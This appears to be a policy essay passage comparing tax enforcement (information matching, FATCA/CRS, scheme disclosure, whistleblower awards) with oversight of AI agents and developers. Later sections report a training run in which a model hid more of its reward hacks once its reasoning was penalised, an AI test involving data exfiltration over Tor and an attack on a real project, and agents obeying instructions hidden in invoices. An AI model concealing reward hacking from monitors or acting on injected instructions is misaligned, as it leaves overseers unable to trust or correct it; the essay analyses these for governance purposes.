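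There are no newer measured rates. The IRS projected that in 2022 this last category caused $179 billion of a $381 billion gap, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*. But that projection adjusts results from the 2014–2016 audits to fit later tax returns, as Johnson explains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS was supposed to publish an update in fall 2025 but lists it as delayed.

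The estimates of misreporting for partnerships and S corporations are probably too low. These businesses report each owner's share of the profit to the IRS, and Risler and colleagues put misreporting of this income, together with income from estates and trusts, at 12%. But the owner often controls the business. If the business understates its profit, its report and the owner's tax return will agree, and both will be wrong. The IRS found a higher rate when it audited S corporations themselves, which suggests that this is common.

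### What firms in Ecuador did

In 2011, Ecuador's tax agency began checking company tax returns against third-party records on a large scale. It worked out each company's sales from its customers' purchase records, card payments, customs data and bank records, and found that 24% of company returns reported less revenue than these records showed. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed nearly 8,000 companies and asked them to correct their returns.

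*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that only 11% to 19% of companies filed a correction after the email, depending on the year of the return. Some emails never arrived, but companies also had little to fear from ignoring them, because the agency could not prosecute a company for failing to respond unless it had delivered a written notice by hand.

Companies that did raise their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by an average of 96 cents for every extra dollar. In the study's sample notice, the agency had calculated revenue of $255,300 and the company had declared $190,500, a difference of $64,800. An average company that adjusted its return would have added about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs. Its profit would have risen by about $2,400 and its tax by about $500.

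Some of these costs may have been real. A company that hides sales has a reason to hide the costs of those sales too, because a small business attracts less attention than a large one with a suspiciously low profit. But companies most often added to "Other Administrative Costs", which are difficult to check, and Carrillo and colleagues found that they offset large and small discrepancies to about the same extent. Only a full audit could separate real costs from invented ones, and the agency had turned to matching to avoid such audits.

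Some of the notices also revealed how much the agency knew. When a notice gave the agency's figure, 36% of the companies that filed a correction matched it exactly, and those that raised their revenue closed 93% of the difference on average, compared with 36% when the notice gave no figure. Giving the figure therefore increased declared revenue, but it also showed companies where they could stop raising it. The agency's figure was a minimum, since it generally left out cash sales to consumers.

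Matching is even less effective against avoidance, where the reported facts are true and the dispute is over the law. In the trust scheme, a broker's record of the $20 million sale would match the taxpayer's return.

### Money held abroad

Banks in other countries were long outside this system. The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), passed in 2010, requires them to report accounts held by Americans. Banks that refuse face a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. In 2014, governments agreed on a similar system for other countries, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Under it, each bank reports to its own government, which passes the information to the account holder's home country every year. Together the two cover more than 100 jurisdictions and close to $17 trillion in financial assets, according to *When Bankers Become Informants* (2025). The random audits that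 missed so many hidden accounts took place before the IRS started receiving reports from foreign banks in 2014.

Before these reforms, owners failed to declare more than 90% of their offshore financial wealth, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026), which puts that wealth at 7% of world GDP. The best evidence of a change comes from bank deposits. *Exchange of information and bank deposits in international financial centres* associates the start of automatic exchange with a 22% fall in the deposits that residents of other countries hold in such centres. An earlier system, in which a government had to ask about a particular person, was associated with a fall of about 10%.

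A fall in deposits does not prove that the owners started paying tax. More direct research on Denmark found that the CRS exposed two-thirds of the country's hidden offshore wealth. Denmark has an unusually capable tax agency, so the result may not carry over to countries that cannot follow up on the information they receive. The campaign group Tax Justice Network has examined the claim that the same might be true everywhere, but few outsiders can check because governments restrict access to the data. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, obtained figures from 16 countries, covering about 30% of the total reported for 2022, and found that the amount and quality of the information had improved substantially.

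The CRS also has gaps. It covers most bank deposits, investments held in custody and life insurance contracts, but not a house, a painting or a gold bar that someone owns directly. The United States never joined it, and some money seems to have moved elsewhere instead of returning to its owners' home countries. CIJ Europe's *Common reporting standard helps curb tax evasion* (2025), citing a German study, reports that the real owner behind a company can be hard to find even when banks report the account.

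The evidence on FATCA is less encouraging. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023) shows that Americans hold about $4 trillion in foreign accounts, almost half of it in tax havens. Account balances fell slightly when reporting began but had returned to their pre-2015 level by 2018, according to the Tax Policy Center's *$4 Trillion In US Wealth Is Stashed Overseas*. However, owning a foreign account is legal, so the owners may have kept the money there and begun to pay tax on it.

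The clearest revenue figure comes from the US crackdown on foreign banks that preceded FATCA. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) found in *Taxing Hidden Wealth* that the crackdown led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion and brought in an extra $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in tax a year. That is well under 1% of what individuals under-report.

### What makes a good reporter

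Wages are the easiest income to check because employers are close to ideal reporters. An employer knows what it paid without asking the worker. It gains little by understating the figure, since wages reduce its taxable profit. And because a wage is a number, a computer can compare the employer's figure with the worker's. An employer and a worker could still agree on cash payments, but in a large company too many people would know, and one of them might report it.

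Ecuador used the same conflict of interest between buyers and sellers. A company that wanted to deduct a purchase had to name the supplier, which revealed the supplier's sales. Foreign banks were less willing to report because secrecy was part of what they sold, so the United States had to make failing to report cost them more than reporting.

Even a good report is useless unless the tax agency can match it to a taxpayer and act when it differs from the taxpayer's return. Denmark could do both, but Ecuador could often match reports to taxpayers without being able to act on the differences.

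### Who could report on AI agents

Several kinds of company already keep records that could help a regulator of AI agents:

| Reporter | What it can count | What it may be unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing time used by each customer | What the computing was for |
| Chip maker | Chips sold and their first buyer | Who uses them after resale or rental |
| Payment firm | Amounts, dates, payer and recipient | Whether a person or an agent made the decision, and why |
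| Website | Accounts opened, logins and requests | Who is behind an account |

Matching requires two reports to compare, so the company that runs an agent would have to file one too. Under the $10,000 approval rule, for example, the company could report the approvals its staff gave, and its bank could report the total paid to each supplier. If one supplier received $50,000 in an afternoon and the company listed no approvals, a computer could flag the case for officials to examine.

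Computing time is a harder case. Cloud providers measure it accurately because they charge for it, but it matters to a regulator only as a sign of something else, such as the training of a dangerous model. A developer whose total became visible could say that it had used most of the time to serve customers, much as companies in Ecuador claimed new administrative costs. Better training methods also let developers build stronger models with the same amount of computing time, whereas a dollar of interest remains a dollar of taxable income however skilled the investor is.

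### Registering agents

Tax matching depends on taxpayer numbers, and AI agents have no equivalent. If an agent pays a supplier through three banks and opens accounts on five websites, the reports may seem to be about eight unrelated customers. During the UK AI Security Institute incident, data left the test network through Tor, so a website receiving it would have had trouble tracing it to the institute.

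In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) proposes a registry that would help with this. Each agent would have a public, lasting identity, and if lawmakers chose to hold its user or developer liable, the registry would name that person or company. She compares this to company registration, which tells people where to deliver legal papers, and to the surnames that China's Qin dynasty imposed on its population from the fourth century BCE. Governments wanted fixed names and land records partly so that they could collect tax.

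People and businesses that deal with an agent would have to check its registration, as a bank must check a company's registration before opening an account for it. If the government revoked the registration, they would have to stop dealing with the agent, and it would quickly lose most of its economic value. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". She proposes a similar duty for commercial buyers of the most advanced models, who might have to check a model's status every time they use it.

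Registration would be harder for agents than for people because it is unclear what counts as one agent. A company can run a thousand copies of an agent, change the underlying model overnight or let one agent hire others. If each copy had its own registration number, a company could stay below a limit by dividing the work among them. Regulators could prevent this by adding up the work of all the copies under the responsible company's number. But that company might be a shell with no staff or assets, the same problem tax agencies have with offshore accounts.

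Some agents may have no responsible company. The economist James Broughel discusses an August 2026 essay in which Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson consider "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution. Even these agents have to buy computing power and move money, so Cowen and Pearson would penalise firms that serve unregistered agents. They admit that an agent could escape by using private hardware, stolen credentials or cryptocurrency.

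Broughel replies that banks have the same trouble with false identities and shell companies, and that nobody abandons the rules because of it. He thinks people should judge such a system by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. That is a sensible standard for tax, since an agency that recovers 90% of unpaid tax has solved most of its problem. It is less reassuring for AI agents, because the few that avoid registration could do most of the harm.

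Controlling access through banks and cloud providers also gives officials a power they can misuse. Under Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. To guard against this, Broughel proposes writing the rule openly into law and aiming it at conduct that nobody defends. Operators would also need a quick way to appeal, because a business could fail if its agent lost its registration by mistake.

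### What no third party sees

Third parties can report only a company's dealings with outsiders. A developer's agents may write code or run experiments on its own computers without paying anyone or opening an account on a website. The developer's electricity supplier would know that the computers were busy, but not what they were doing. Third parties would see even less if a person ran a downloaded model on a home computer.

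Other harms occur in transactions that look normal. An agent might give a customer misleading advice and then process the sale correctly, or write a safety test that overlooks a fault. The bank would report the right payment and the cloud provider would report the right number of hours. Neither report would reveal the harm, so a regulator would still need someone who could judge the agent's work.

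### When the reporter is not independent

Banks and cloud providers may soon use AI agents to prepare their reports, which could make the reports less reliable. If two reporters each miss 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25%. If both use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, they could both miss the full 5%. An agent might also follow instructions that another agent has hidden in an invoice. And when agents replace the staff who handle payroll or billing, fewer people can notice a false report and expose it.

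Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring reporters to use simple software that copies figures straight from billing records. A cloud provider that charged a customer for a million hours would then have to keep a second, false set of billing records to report only half a million.

The provider might still want to protect an important customer. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power, so they would lose money if a regulator restricted Anthropic's models. Penalties for false reports can offset this interest, as the threat of a 30% tax did for foreign banks. The problem is harder with a company like Google, which develops models, designs chips and runs its own data centres. A report from its cloud business about its AI lab is close to a self-report, like an S corporation's report on its controlling owner, and there may be no invoice to check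 it against.

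## Disclosure by the regulated party

A bank can report how much a trust received for an asset, but it doesn't know why anyone set up the trust. The taxpayer and the advisers do, so tax agencies also require them to explain certain arrangements. This can narrow the analytic gap as well as the information gap because the explanation comes from people who understand the scheme, although they usually lose money if the agency understands it too.

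### Schemes reported by the people who sell them

The United Kingdom introduced its Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) rules in 2004. A promoter, meaning someone who designs or markets a scheme, generally has to explain it to HMRC within five working days of offering it to clients. The duty depends on whether the scheme has "hallmarks", or signs of avoidance, such as a fee linked to the tax saved or a wish to keep the method secret from HMRC. HMRC then issues a reference number, which the promoter passes on to clients. Clients put the number on their tax returns, so HMRC can see who is using the scheme as well as how it works.

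In 2018, the European Union adopted a similar law, known as DAC6, for cross-border arrangements. Advisers have 30 days to report, and governments share the reports through a common database. If professional secrecy prevents a lawyer from reporting, the duty passes to another adviser or to the taxpayer.

In the United States, advisers and taxpayers must report listed transactions, the schemes the IRS has identified as tax avoidance, and anything substantially similar. They must also report some broader categories, such as very large losses.

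Putting the duty to disclose on advisers makes sense because clients often don't understand what they have bought. In Bloomberg Government's *A High-Tech Traffic Cop at the IRS Can Catch Tax Shelter Abusers* (2026), former IRS commissioner Danny Werfel describes a scheme that promised investors a $250,000 charitable deduction for $50,000. At a 37% tax rate, the deduction would save $92,500 in tax. Werfel thinks most buyers believe such schemes are legal, and by the time the IRS objects, the promoter has collected the fees and moved on.

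### How a filing on the $80 million loss would travel

Suppose an American adviser starts selling the trust scheme in January, before the IRS has heard of it. The scheme is not on the list yet, but an individual's loss of $2 million or more in one year is generally reportable, so the duty to disclose still applies.

1. By April 30 the adviser files a form that describes the steps and the expected tax benefit. The IRS sends back a number.
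2. The adviser gives the number to each client and keeps a list of their names.
3. Each client attaches a form with the number to that year's tax return, and sends a copy to the IRS's Office of Tax Shelter Analysis.
4. An analyst there notices that the person deducting the loss is not the one who suffered it. The IRS asks for the client list, which the adviser has to hand over within 20 business days.
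5. The IRS audits the clients, and the Treasury proposes to make the scheme a listed transaction.
6. Congress extends its 2004 fix for partnerships to trusts.

The analyst in step 4 only has to follow an explanation, which is much easier than working out the scheme from a trust agreement and a record of a sale. But an adviser can write a vague description, and nothing forces the government to take the last two steps.

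### What agencies did with the reports

Promoters had disclosed more than 2,000 schemes under DOTAS by 2012, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance: tackling marketed avoidance schemes*. The disclosures contributed to dozens of changes in the law. New disclosures fell from several hundred a year at the start to little more than a hundred. Some of that fall probably came from promoters giving up on schemes and some from promoters no longer reporting them, but the number of disclosures doesn't show how much came from each.

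Closing a loophole also didn't settle the cases of people who had already used it. The auditors found that HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. By then the agency understood many of these schemes, so the main problem was a lack of capacity to resolve the cases.

The evidence on DAC6 is weaker. In *Combatting harmful tax regimes and corporate tax avoidance* (2024), the European Court of Auditors criticised the member states it examined for doing little to check the quality of the reports and making little use of them. It is hard to tell whether the law has reduced avoidance, because member states introduced it alongside other anti-avoidance measures and all at about the same time, which leaves no obvious group of countries for comparison.

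The IRS may also struggle to use the disclosures it receives. Werfel writes that the agency has lost tens of thousands of employees and that promoters are selling shelters aggressively because they believe nobody is watching. He expects AI to help the IRS flag taxpayers who use these shelters within the three years it usually has to audit a return.

### Court rulings against IRS listing notices

For years the IRS listed a transaction simply by publishing a notice, which let it respond fairly quickly to a new scheme. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held in *CIC Services v. IRS* that an adviser could challenge such a notice without first breaking it and risking penalties. The next year, in *Mann Construction v. United States*, a federal appeals court set aside a notice about trusts that held life insurance because the IRS had not given the public a chance to comment. The US Tax Court then did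 the same to a notice about inflated deductions for promising not to develop land.

The IRS now lists transactions through regulations, with a public consultation. For the land deductions, the final rule came 22 months after the December 2022 proposal. The 2008 notice on the trust scheme is open to the same objection. The rulings may also help explain why the government's September 2026 notice on currency elections and swaps warned investors but did not list any transactions.

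Consultation protects people from a reporting duty that officials might have drawn too broadly, which matters because the penalties for failing to report are heavy. It also gives promoters almost two years' notice of the likely final rule.

### Schedule UTP and companies' reserves

Large companies often design their own tax positions, so there may be no promoter to report them. But the companies keep a record of their doubts about these positions. Under US accounting rules, a company that claims a tax benefit it might lose has to record a reserve in its accounts. If it claims $10 million and expects to keep only $6 million after a dispute, it records a reserve of $4 million. It has to assume that the tax agency will examine the position with full knowledge of the facts, so it can't record a smaller reserve because an audit is unlikely.

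From 2010 the IRS required large companies to list the positions behind these reserves on a form called Schedule UTP, for "uncertain tax positions". A company describes each position briefly and ranks them by size, but doesn't reveal the amounts. The IRS also promised some restraint in asking for the documents behind the reserves, since companies feared that they were showing auditors where their arguments were weakest.

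Erin Towery, an accounting researcher, compared companies' accounts with their confidential tax returns in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting for Income Taxes* (2017). After Schedule UTP took effect, companies recorded smaller reserves but did not claim smaller tax benefits. The most natural explanation is that some companies changed their accounting to avoid the form and left their tax planning alone, though some may have obtained stronger legal advice, which would justify a smaller reserve. If companies did change their accounting to avoid the form, the IRS missed positions it had hoped to see, and investors lost some reliable information about the tax those companies might owe.

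### Punishing and learning

People will disclose less to a regulator that punishes whatever they disclose, but they have no reason to change their behaviour if it never acts on what it learns.

The usual compromise is a lighter penalty for people who disclose. In the United States, a taxpayer who discloses an ordinary position can often avoid the standard 20% penalty with a fairly weak legal argument, while one who stays silent needs a stronger argument. The penalty for transactions that lack economic substance doubles from 20% to 40% if the taxpayer doesn't disclose them.

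The trust scheme shows how little this compromise can achieve alone. The tax at stake is $29.6 million. Suppose the IRS would defeat the scheme half the time if the taxpayer disclosed it, but would otherwise find and defeat it only 10% of the time.

| Taxpayer's choice | Chance of losing | Penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | 50% | 20% | $17.8 million |
| Disclose, with no penalty at all | 50% | 0% | $14.8 million |
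| Stay silent | 10% | 40% | $4.1 million |

Staying silent costs the taxpayer much less than disclosing, even if the IRS waives the whole penalty for those who disclose, because most of the cost of disclosing is the tax itself. To make the taxpayer indifferent between disclosing with a 20% penalty and staying silent, the penalty for silence would have to be 500%, or the chance of losing after staying silent would have to rise to about 43%. A discount on penalties therefore works best when audits and third-party reports would probably have exposed the scheme anyway. Requiring advisers to disclose also helps, because once the adviser has filed, the client is much less likely to stay hidden.

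Regulators can also learn from a disclosure without punishing the party that made it, by changing the rule only for the future. The UK government did not do this in February 2012, when it announced rule changes against two schemes that Barclays had disclosed to HMRC and made one of the changes retroactive to the previous December. It said the changes would protect more than £500 million in tax. Barclays had signed a code promising not to avoid tax in this way, so it had little right to complain. But another bank's tax department could reasonably conclude that telling HMRC early had cost Barclays money.

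### A penalty on written reasoning

When no one at the developer or deployer understands an AI agent's plan, the agent's written reasoning is the closest thing to a disclosure. In October 2026, Google published evidence that penalties can reduce this kind of disclosure too.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common,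 and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of which were silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of which were silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who judged the run only by the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. In that run, the model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is only one small run, and a different model or a weaker penalty might change the result.

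As with Schedule UTP, the disclosures shrank but the conduct did not. The companies, however, presumably knew what they were doing. Training can produce the same effect without the model or the developer deciding to hide anything, because it rewards whatever reasoning escapes the penalty. A promise of leniency might persuade a company's tax director, but it would not prevent this. The developer has to avoid penalising the reasoning at all, and Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise a model's reasoning.

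Developers can still act on what they read. If a model writes that it will pass a test by editing the answer file, developers can lock the file or repair the test. This resembles closing a tax loophole for everyone without fining the person who reported it. Some risk remains, because a developer who keeps only the model versions with harmless-looking reasoning is still selecting for models that don't disclose their plans, although more weakly than by penalizing disclosure directly.

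### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects staff who report dangers.

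Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Developers who sign the code also agree to give the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Commission must take these commitments into account when it sets a fine, which gives developers a small reward for openness.

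These duties have the same weakness as the definition of a listed transaction, because a developer must first decide that an event fits the definition. Most of California's categories of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project might not have qualified, because nobody was hurt. But regulators often most need to learn from near misses like this one. Wider definitions would cover more near misses but also produce many trivial reports.

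### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models, and the evaluator METR has reviewed several of them. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, among other things.

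METR looked much more closely at the next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The public version described a significant speed-up in research from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

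So the public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, a technique a tax adviser would recognise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it concluded that the report had understated the acceleration, and that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

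METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Brinsa, the evaluators would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Readers cannot check most of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

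Earlier reviews were redacted much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported no redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. But that review was based only on Anthropic's internal report. For the November assessment, METR saw internal training data and interviewed researchers, so there was far more to redact. Anthropic would probably have shared less if it had insisted on publishing everything it shared.

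Anthropic's reason for keeping details from the public is fair, because faster progress at rival companies could be dangerous. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing that progress. But its reason does not justify withholding the evidence from a regulator that can keep it confidential. Companies give the IRS sensitive information every year because the law makes tax returns confidential, and California similarly exempts developers' incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. That would give officials the missing facts, but they would still need people who could interpret them, and even METR's specialists were left with a range of 1.3 to three.

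## Whistleblowers

A regulator who relies on a company's own disclosures learns mostly what the company is willing to admit. The company's staff often know more than it discloses. Whistleblowers are insiders, such as employees or advisers, who report suspected wrongdoing, and many governments protect or pay them.

### What an insider can add

Auditors start with a tax return and look for signs that something is wrong. An insider can tell them which client, account and year to look at, and often what each step was for. In the trust scheme, a junior lawyer at the firm selling it could narrow the information gap by handing over the client list, and the analytic gap by supplying a memo explaining what the sub-trust was for.

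### The IRS programme

Congress set up the current US programme in 2006. The IRS generally has to pay whistleblowers whose information substantially contributes to a case that collects money, according to the IRS Whistleblower Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The whistleblower must sign the claim under penalty of perjury, and more than $2 million must be in dispute. If the target is an individual, their gross income must also have exceeded $200,000 in one of the years concerned. The award is 15% to 30% of what the IRS collects, but can be lower if the case rests mainly on public information or if the whistleblower planned and started the scheme. In smaller cases the IRS can choose whether to pay an award.

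If a tip about the trust scheme led the IRS to collect the $29.6 million in unpaid tax, the award would be between $4.4 million and $8.9 million.

In fiscal year 2024 the IRS paid whistleblowers 105 awards worth $123.5 million, or 26% of the $474.7 million it collected in those cases. Twenty-one of the awards accounted for over 97% of the money. According to the IRS (2026), its whistleblower programme recovered more than $8 billion and paid out more than $1.4 billion between 2007 and July 2026.

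The long wait for payment is the programme's most obvious weakness. Whistleblowers who received one of the larger awards in 2024 had waited an average of 10.87 years after filing their claims, according to TAF Coalition's *FY 2024 at the IRS Whistleblower Office*. The Whistleblower Office's own work took about one of those years. Most of the rest went on audits, appeals, lawsuits and collection, because the IRS cannot pay until the taxpayer can no longer claim the money back.

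The office can shorten the wait by paying for parts of a case as they finish, and it paid 89% of its 2024 award money this way. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, complains that a September 2024 change to the IRS manual makes whistleblowers wait for all related cases to end. The office calls the change a clarification and plans to keep making partial payments. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Advocates Urge Passage, Expansion of the IRS Whistleblower Program Improvement Act*, a bill in Congress would add interest to late awards, but only from a year after the IRS has recovered all the money in the case. The bill would therefore do little about the years before that.

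### UBS and Bradley Birkenfeld

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American, was a private banker in Geneva for UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. In 2007 he told the US authorities how UBS bankers travelled to the United States to find rich clients and helped them hide money in Swiss accounts. No auditor could have learned this from a client's tax return. In February 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million and began handing over customers' names. This started the crackdown that later showed how much the random audits had missed.

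Birkenfeld had by then pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors accepted that his information was valuable, but said he had held back his own part in helping his biggest client, a property developer, evade tax. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, and he served about two and a half years. In September 2012, shortly after his release, the IRS awarded him $104 million, then the largest award to an individual whistleblower, according to Whistleblower Network News.

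The award was only 13% of what UBS paid, because part of that payment did not count as tax proceeds. In 2018 Congress widened the definition of proceeds to include criminal fines and penalties for breaking reporting rules.

The case gave potential informants reasons both to come forward and to stay silent. The people who know most about a scheme have often helped to run it, so the threat of prison discourages them from reporting it. But if the government promised everyone immunity and a full award, a promoter could profit from selling a scheme for years and then collect an award for reporting the clients. Reducing the award for whoever planned the scheme is a reasonable compromise, although a banker like Birkenfeld would still want to know whether he faced prison before coming forward.

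### Evidence on deterrence

Whistleblowers' tips bring in about 0.01% of the IRS's total revenue. The programme could still be worth much more than that if fear of informants deters people whom nobody ever reports.

Some of the best evidence comes from Liechtenstein. In 2002 Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician, copied customer records from LGT Bank and later sold them to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The public found out on February 14, 2008, when German police detained the chief executive of Deutsche Post on charges of tax evasion. Kieber's leak seems to have been the first of customer data from a bank in a tax haven.

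*The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) compared the deposits that foreigners held in 15 tax havens and 23 other banking centres. Deposits in the two groups had grown at about the same rate until the end of 2007. In the quarter of the leak, deposits in the havens fell more than 10 percentage points behind. Deposits that banks held with each other showed no such gap, so a general shock to banks in tax havens is an unlikely explanation. The US case against UBS cannot explain the gap either, because it began six months later.

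The researchers then looked at the share prices of Swiss banks that later admitted helping Americans evade tax or came under US investigation for it. Within four days of the news, these banks had lost 2.2% of their value, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. Those under investigation lost 6.1%, while Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion lost nothing. Investors evidently expected the banks to get less business from tax evaders.

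Twelve later leaks, including the Panama Papers, had much smaller effects, with deposits in havens falling behind by about 2.5 points. Johannesen and Stolper think that account holders learned from the first leak that leaks could happen, and learned little new from the later ones. Some owners may also have moved their money into shares or property instead of paying tax on it.

Eli Amir, Adi Lazar and Shai Levi studied a hotline that Israel's tax authority launched in February 2013 with a large advertising campaign. According to their summary on Austaxpolicy, tax collections from companies rose soon afterwards, while collections from employees, whose employers deduct the tax from their pay, rose little or not at all. Among 21 industries, the increase occurred only in those the tax authority considered prone to evasion. The tips themselves brought in almost nothing, because the authority had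 too few staff to process them. When the state auditor and the press revealed this in 2014, collections from companies fell.

This evidence comes from one hotline in one country, and company tax payments vary for many reasons. But the fall is hard to explain unless companies had feared the hotline and then stopped fearing it.

Two American studies suggest that whistleblowers deter avoidance as well as evasion. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* examined companies whose employees had complained to the government about retaliation for whistleblowing. The sample was 317 large listed companies with complaints from 2003 to 2010, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*. Compared with similar companies, they became less aggressive about tax and remained so for at least two years after the year of the complaint. Some of them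 would probably have become less aggressive anyway, since employees are most likely to complain when a company's conduct is unusually bad.

The other study compared New York companies with similar companies in neighbouring states after New York passed a law protecting tax whistleblowers. The New York companies' effective state tax rates rose by 7.1% on average, and by 34.9% among the most aggressive avoiders, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Protecting Tax Whistleblowers Pays Off*. The companies cut back on several avoidance techniques, such as moving money overseas. Because the law applied to every company in the state, this result depends less on which companies had an unhappy employee.

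### False tips, reprisals and poor follow-up

Critics worry that rewards attract cranks and people with grudges. The IRS's reasons for closing claims in fiscal year 2024 partly support them:

| Outcome | Claims closed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No issue the IRS could act on | 9,651 | 73% |
| Valid issue, but too little money at stake | 1,451 | 11% |
| Award paid | 700 | 5% |
| Valid issue, but too late to assess the tax | 613 | 5% |
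| Other | 806 | 6% |

Many claims in the first row are probably too vague to check rather than dishonest. The office opens a separate claim for each taxpayer a whistleblower names, so one person can add hundreds, and some have done so using only public information. Tips that passed the screening did much better. The 700 claims that ended in an award compare with 128 where an examination found nothing to change on the points the whistleblower had raised, and nine where auditors already knew about the problem.

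According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, Wilde also found that companies that employees complained about were significantly more likely than others to have misreported their finances beforehand. This counts against the idea that most informants are merely bitter.

Retaliation is a more serious problem. Wilde's sample can't show how common it is, because it includes only companies where an employee had complained of retaliation. Congress did not give tax whistleblowers specific protection against it until 2019. Even a worker who wins a retaliation case may have trouble finding another job in the same industry, and a whistleblower award that arrives 11 years later doesn't cover living expenses in the meantime.

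The table also shows how much useful information the IRS wastes. It closed 2,064 claims that raised a valid issue but were too small or too late, almost three times as many as it paid. This capacity gap may be growing. Submissions reached record levels after the IRS put its claim form online. Meanwhile, the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that enforcement activity declined in fiscal year 2025 after staffing fell. The Israeli results suggest that deterrence will suffer if taxpayers notice the gap.

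### Why large groups struggle to keep a secret

Third-party reporting would fail if employers and workers agreed to report false wages. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), the economists Henrik Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez explain why this is rare in large companies. A large company needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees see them. Any of them might reveal a fraud, out of conscience, anger, hope of a reward or carelessness, and the records could prove it.

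Suppose that N people know about a fraud and that each has a probability p of revealing it, independently of the others. The fraud stays secret with probability:

(1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, this is 90% for 10 people, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500.

Rewards also raise the price of an insider's silence. If a company evades $10 million in tax and any insider could earn 15% of that by reporting it, the company would have to offer each of them $1.5 million to stay quiet. With seven insiders, the bribes would exceed the tax saved. But if the award takes 11 years to arrive and insiders discount future money at 10% a year, it is worth only about $526,000 today, and the company could bribe 19 of them for less than the tax saved. Paying awards faster would therefore make collusion harder even if the percentage stayed the same.

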